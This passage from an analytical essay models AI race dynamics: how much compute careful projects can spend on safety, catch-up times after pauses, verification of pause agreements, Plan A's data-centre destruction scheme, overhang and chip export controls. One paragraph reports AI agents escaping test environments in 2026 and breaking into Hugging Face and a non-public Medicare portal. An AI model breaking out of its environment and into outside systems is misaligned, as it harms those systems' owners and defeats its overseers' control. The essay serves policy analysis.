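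To stay under the ceiling, the project has to make its final model 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months with all the project's compute in safety research, so the work takes at least 17 months. The one-year limit on delay gives the project 30 months in all. Nobody knows how productive safety research will be, and if it is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

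The 12-month delay is also safe only if a rival needs at least that long to catch up. Under Gan's equations, a follower with a ninth of the leader's research compute needs about 8.4 months to catch up, so it would overtake the careful project before the year of safety research ended. A careful project that is already behind would fall further behind from the first day.

The benefit of a careful project's precautions also depends on what happens after the first project finishes. In the main case, Gan assumes that the first project to complete the takeoff ends the danger from all the others, for example by taking defensive measures. A joint 24-month pause then cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent. If the other project instead continues to the end and remains dangerous, the chance is 79 per cent. A careful project that finishes second might therefore reduce the total risk very little,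 however safe its own models are.

### The least research a leader can do

A careful project that leads can keep its place with only 0.86 per cent of its compute in capability research, by Gan's estimate. Diffusion stops once the two projects are level, so the leader then only has to match the follower's own research:

minimum share = leader's normal share × (follower's research compute ÷ leader's normal research compute)

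The estimate is so low because the assumed lag and catch-up time imply that Gan's follower does research as if it had only 1.7 per cent of the leader's normal research compute. The table shows how the minimum changes if the follower has more compute and the leader's normal share is 50 per cent.

| Follower's research compute, relative to the leader's normal amount | Leader's minimum research share |
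|---|---|
| 1.7% (Gan) | 0.86% |
| One ninth | 5.6% |
| One fifth | 10% |
| 1 ÷ 3.5 | 14% |
| One half | 25% |
| Equal | 50% |

At Parrack's compute ratio between two leading companies, the leader must use at least 14 per cent of its compute for capability research to stay ahead, just below Larsen and Dean's proposed cap of 15 per cent. If both companies normally use 64 per cent, as in the sample disclosure, the minimum rises to 18 per cent, and a leader that kept to the cap would eventually lose its place.

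Even where the minimum is very low, a leader may want to stay well above it. In Gan's scenario, a leader that puts 0.85 per cent of its compute into research takes 46.9 months to complete the takeoff instead of 18, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes.

### Time lost through carelessness

A less careful project can also lose time through accidents. Parrack argues that pacing may not slow the United States down at all, and compares it to runners pacing themselves over a long race. The main example is OpenAI, which lost "weeks to months" in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Over the summer its AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They also got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving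 agents.

Suppose the less careful project makes no progress for part of each year because of setbacks. The table shows how much research compute a careful project with no setbacks could give up and still advance as fast as the less careful one.

| Time the less careful project loses each year | Research compute given up, counting research speed only | Research compute given up, including training |
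|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8% | 5% |
| 1 month | 16% | 11% |
| 2 months | 31% | 21% |
| 3 months | 44% | 31% |
| 6 months | 75% | 59% |

In Gan's reference split, safety research uses 5 per cent of compute. If all of it came out of capability research, that research would fall by about 9 per cent. Avoiding two or three weeks of setbacks a year would make up for this. But a project that limits itself to 15 per cent while its rival uses 64 per cent gives up 77 per cent of its research compute. The rival would have to lose more than six months every year to slow to the same speed, or about eight months if training is included. Avoiding the setbacks Parrack describes could therefore offset the slowdown from moderate precautions, but not from a strict cap.

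These setbacks may also have delayed OpenAI's progress by less time than they lasted. If its researchers kept running experiments during a pause, the delay would be much shorter than the pause, as in Lifland's estimate for postponed pretraining. A cancelled release costs revenue, but the company may still be able to use the model internally. Training runs also fail at careful projects, and Parrack's argument applies only to setbacks that more caution would have prevented.

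### The incentive to cut safety

A project that has fallen behind may be tempted to give up its precautions, especially if they use much of its compute. With Gan's reference split, moving all safety compute into capability research raises that research's share from 50 to 55 per cent and makes the research about 5 per cent faster. If its rival has equal compute and keeps the original split, and neither learns from the other, a project one month behind would need 20 months to catch up, and one six months behind would need ten years.

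If both projects follow the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, but the one behind secretly uses its safety compute for capabilities, its research becomes about 1.7 times as fast. It could close a one-month gap in about six weeks and a six-month gap in a little over eight months. Stricter limits therefore make cheating more rewarding, especially for a project that is only just behind.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises an economic model of this incentive by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager. Competitors divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which helps them win. Safety tends to be high when one competitor is far ahead, because the leader has little to fear from the others. It is lower when competitors are evenly matched, and can be lowest when one is only slightly ahead, because those behind may then find it worth trading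 safety for performance.

Cheaper compute makes identical competitors safer only if increasing spending on safety and performance by the same proportion improves safety faster. If stronger systems are increasingly hard to make safe, cheaper compute reduces safety.

In the model, giving a careful follower more chips does not always make disaster less likely. A very large subsidy can put one competitor so far ahead that it can be safe without losing its lead. A modest subsidy to a follower brings it closer to the leader and makes both more likely to take risks, so subsidising the leader is usually better. But if the careful project's rival believes there is almost no risk of disaster, helping the careful project is typically better. If the rival is only somewhat less cautious, the answer is unclear.

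These results depend on the model's assumptions about costs and beliefs, and the summary includes no evidence from real companies. The summary recommends making help depend on how a project behaves, for example by selling compute at a discount to projects that pass a safety audit. A careful project would then lose some of its chips if it dropped its precautions to catch up.

Projects may also be more willing to limit themselves if they can check that their rivals are doing the same. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish how they use their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and to have outside auditors verify it. They argue that strict auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a rival limited to using 15 per cent for capability research could secretly use 21 per cent and do that research about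 18 per cent faster. Over a year, it would gain about two months on an honest project with the same number of chips.

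## How catch-up time changes while compute keeps growing

The catch-up times given so far are for a follower that starts today. Catching up takes less time after a joint pause, because chips accumulate during the pause while the capability gap stays the same. Shorter catch-up times help a careful follower but threaten a careful leader that relies on having time to respond.

With compute doubling every six months and a research elasticity of 0.5, as Gan assumes, research speed doubles every year. A follower that learns nothing from a halted leader then needs

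catch-up time = (1/γ) × ln(1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) × e^(−γd) ÷ κ)

where γ is the growth rate of research speed (ln 2 ÷ 12 a month), L is the follower's lag when research stops, d is the length of the pause, and κ is the follower's research speed relative to the leader's with equally good models.

A careful project with a fifth of its rival's research compute has a κ of 0.45. If it is six months behind when the rival halts, it needs 8.7 months to reach the rival's level. With a constant stock of chips it would need 11.3 months, so the chips it installs while catching up save it 2.6 months. If both projects paused for a year first, it would then need 4.9 months, and after a two-year pause it would need 2.6 months.

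The table gives Gan's own results for followers that are six months behind when the pause begins. The followers in the first three rows also learn from the leader.

| Follower's research compute, relative to the leader's | No pause | After a one-year pause | After a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (Gan's main case) | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 7.5% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
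| 18% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 100% | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

A two-year pause cuts the catch-up time by about half in Gan's main case and by more than 70 per cent for a follower with half the leader's compute. The reductions differ because diffusion in Gan's model uses no chips, so it doesn't speed up as chips accumulate. For a real follower, more chips would probably speed up diffusion, which would make the 5.7-month estimate too long.

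Compute may also grow more slowly than the fourfold a year Gan assumes. AI 2027's compute forecast projected that the world's stock of compute would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) predicts slower growth as large investments take longer to complete. If compute doubled every nine months, the careful project with a fifth of its rival's compute would need 9.9 months to catch up without a pause, 6.6 months after a one-year pause and 4.4 months after a two-year pause.

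### A careful follower and a halted leader

A less careful leader is unlikely to halt voluntarily, but a government could order it to. A joint pause could also end only for projects that pass a safety test. If a careful project with 18 per cent of the leader's compute passed after a year and the leader did not, the careful project would catch up 4.6 months later.

Compute growth helps the careful project only while the leader stays halted. If both restart on the same day, each has four times the chips it had a year earlier, so the ratio between them is unchanged. Even if the careful project has caught up by the time the leader restarts, a leader with five times as much compute would do research 2.2 times as fast.

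### Agreements that run out of time

Gan uses a simple game to estimate how long two rivals can keep up an agreement to pause if either could secretly resume research. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, undetected cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If inspectors detect the cheating in time, the result is an open race. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is therefore enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because

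0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5

If the cheater needs 12 months to catch up, inspections that take 31 months on average to find a breach give the required chance of finding it before the cheater catches up. Once the cheater needs only 5.7 months, the average has to fall to 15 months, which costs more than twice as much. In Gan's example, neither country would pay for an average shorter than 18 months. That average is enough only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months, which stops being true 18.9 months into the pause.

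| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting research takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has 18% of the leader's compute | 2.5 |
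| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

These dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration. The game also covers only whether cheating is worthwhile, and a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 per cent chance of success. But the direction of the effect is robust, so an agreement that begins with adequate inspections will later need either faster ones or an earlier date for restarting research.

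This matters most for long pauses. *Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes that the United States and China slow AI development from about 2030, pause it at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Forethought quotes a projection from the plan's supplement that compute will grow only 1.3- to 2-fold a year in the later 2030s. At the middle of that range, compute would grow about tenfold during the five-year pause, as much as it does in 20 months in Gan's example. Inspections that barely fit the time available in Gan's example would run out of time just before 2040.

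### The "dry tinder" objection

Forethought's objection to Plan A concerns the compute that would accumulate over the whole decade. The plan holds back software while chips keep accumulating, and Forethought compares the new data centres to dry tinder stacked beside a fire. Compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought takes from the AI Futures Project an estimate that each tenfold increase speeds up a takeoff about fivefold. If the agreement collapsed, the takeoff would therefore be

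5² = 25 times as fast in 2033

5⁴ = 625, or about 600, times as fast in 2040

A takeoff that would otherwise last a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Cheaters could also adopt published but banned algorithms all at once. Many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try.

The figure of 600 is hard to believe. It extrapolates an estimate from a tenfold change in compute to a 10,000-fold change, and the discussion of *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* acknowledges that the elasticity may not be constant even over a tenfold range. A commenter on Forethought's post also points out that some steps take time however many chips there are. If such steps took up one month of a year-long takeoff, more compute could make it at most 12 times as fast.

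The objection doesn't depend on the exact figure, though. Under Gan's gentler assumption, 100 times the compute makes research ten times as fast, and 10,000 times makes it 100 times as fast. A cheater with a fifth of its rival's compute and a six-month lag would need 8.7 months to catch up in 2030, about five weeks in 2033, and less than four days in 2040. Serial steps would lengthen these times, but inspectors would still have far less time than at the start.

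Kokotajlo accepts much of this. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says countries might race with one or two orders of magnitude more compute if the agreement broke down. His answer is to destroy the data centres built after the agreement. Plan A would put American data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. The plan calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*.

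This plan would remove most of the extra speed if it worked. But Forethought doubts that inspectors could detect a breach and destroy the data centres within days, and doubts even more that a government would give the order. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which discourages attacks, the plan requires a country to attack and accept losing its own data centres in return. The attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the other side could rebuild quickly.

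The compute ratio gives China a further reason to hesitate before carrying out its threat. Forethought reports that under Plan A, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 per cent, a ratio of less than two to one. Both would also keep some chips in storage, safe from destruction, in proportion to what they had before the agreement. If only those chips survived, the ratio would return to ten to one, and China would lose most of its gains relative to the United States.

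Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips instead and letting software improve slowly. The response time would then shrink more slowly, but software can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can. This policy might also come close to a complete halt. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, software progress depends on growth in compute for experiments, so freezing the supply of chips would eventually stop software progress too.

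A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion of Plan A proposes the more drastic step of dismantling the chip industry, which they think would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. The reply was that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then matter more. If everyone else's stock grew 100-fold instead, those chips would be a much smaller share of the total.

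### Whether a paused project jumps ahead

All these estimates assume that a project can make good use of its accumulated chips as soon as it restarts. *Overhang* is the extent to which a project could quickly improve its models once it was free to do so. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple cases. A project might resume at its old rate, so that a one-year pause leaves it a year behind, or it might jump straight to where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts expects the truth to be "somewhere in the middle".

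Historical precedents are little help. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no examples, and people discussing the post suggested only partial ones, such as land speed records and the US Navy between the world wars.

The simulations of a tenfold compute cut suggest that a project cannot jump to a better model instantly after a pause, because new algorithms don't improve its past training. But it would train much faster than before the pause, because it has more chips and perhaps better methods. The table applies the same equation to a one-year pause. It assumes that compute normally quadruples and software efficiency triples each year, and that both return to those growth rates after the pause.

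| Time since restart | Months behind the no-pause path, if software also improved during the pause | Months behind, if only chips accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 month | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| 3 months | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 12 months | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| Long run | 0 | 5.3 |

A pause on training alone therefore causes almost no delay in the long run, while a pause that also stops work on algorithms causes a delay of a little over five months. Gan's equations give a similar result. A takeoff that would have taken 18 months takes 11.2 months if it starts after a one-year pause, so it ends 5.2 months late. The results agree partly because compute quadruples each year in both calculations.

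OpenAI's burst of progress in 2026 fits the first of the table's two cases, if gw is right that it came from research accumulated during two years of trouble with pretraining. But OpenAI had not paused. It kept doing research and earning money from its models, and a company under a strict pause would do less of both.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to expect less of a jump. A very large training run goes better if the developer has recently done one a tenth of the size. Better models also bring in revenue, investment and staff, and help with research, so a project that stops improving its models loses some of what it would need to catch up. These losses would be smaller if the project kept serving customers during the pause. Raising the limit on training gradually, instead of lifting it on one day, would also prevent much of the jump.

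### What could change the catch-up time

Governments can lengthen a follower's catch-up time by restricting its chips or its access to the leader's methods. Gan compares three such measures for the follower that needs 12 months to catch up.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 1.3 months |
| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 1.5 months |
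| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months | 2.9 months |

These measures would take different amounts of effort, which Gan doesn't estimate. In the constant-speed version of the model, a 10 per cent cut in the follower's own research and a 10 per cent cut in diffusion each add about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. Protecting algorithms is therefore not inherently more effective than restricting chips.

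Slower chip growth also lengthens catch-up time more after a long pause than the table suggests. For a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute and no diffusion, halving the growth of research capacity raises the catch-up time from 8.7 to 9.8 months if the leader halts today, and from 2.6 to 5.2 months after a two-year pause. A country that plans a long pause therefore has more reason to control chip exports than one that plans a short slowdown. But if the careful project is the one behind, these controls could delay it just as much.

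How the American and Chinese shares of compute change depends mostly on how well the United States enforces its chip controls. Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia in output, so China still depends heavily on the foreign chips that Washington moved to cut off in November. Suppose the United States starts with seven times China's compute, doubles its stock every nine months, and adds 25 chips for every one that China adds, which is about the current ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise to about 11 to one after nine months and 15 to one after 18. If China kept getting smuggled or rented chips, the ratio would rise less or not at all.

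Forecasts for the 2030s are much less certain. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre, and possibly not until the late 2030s if the United States also restricted equipment and components. It thought this could determine whether the American lead nearly disappeared by 2030 or lasted beyond 2035. That forecast predates the latest restrictions, but it suggests a pause lasting into the 2030s would give China time to build the chip industry it now lacks.
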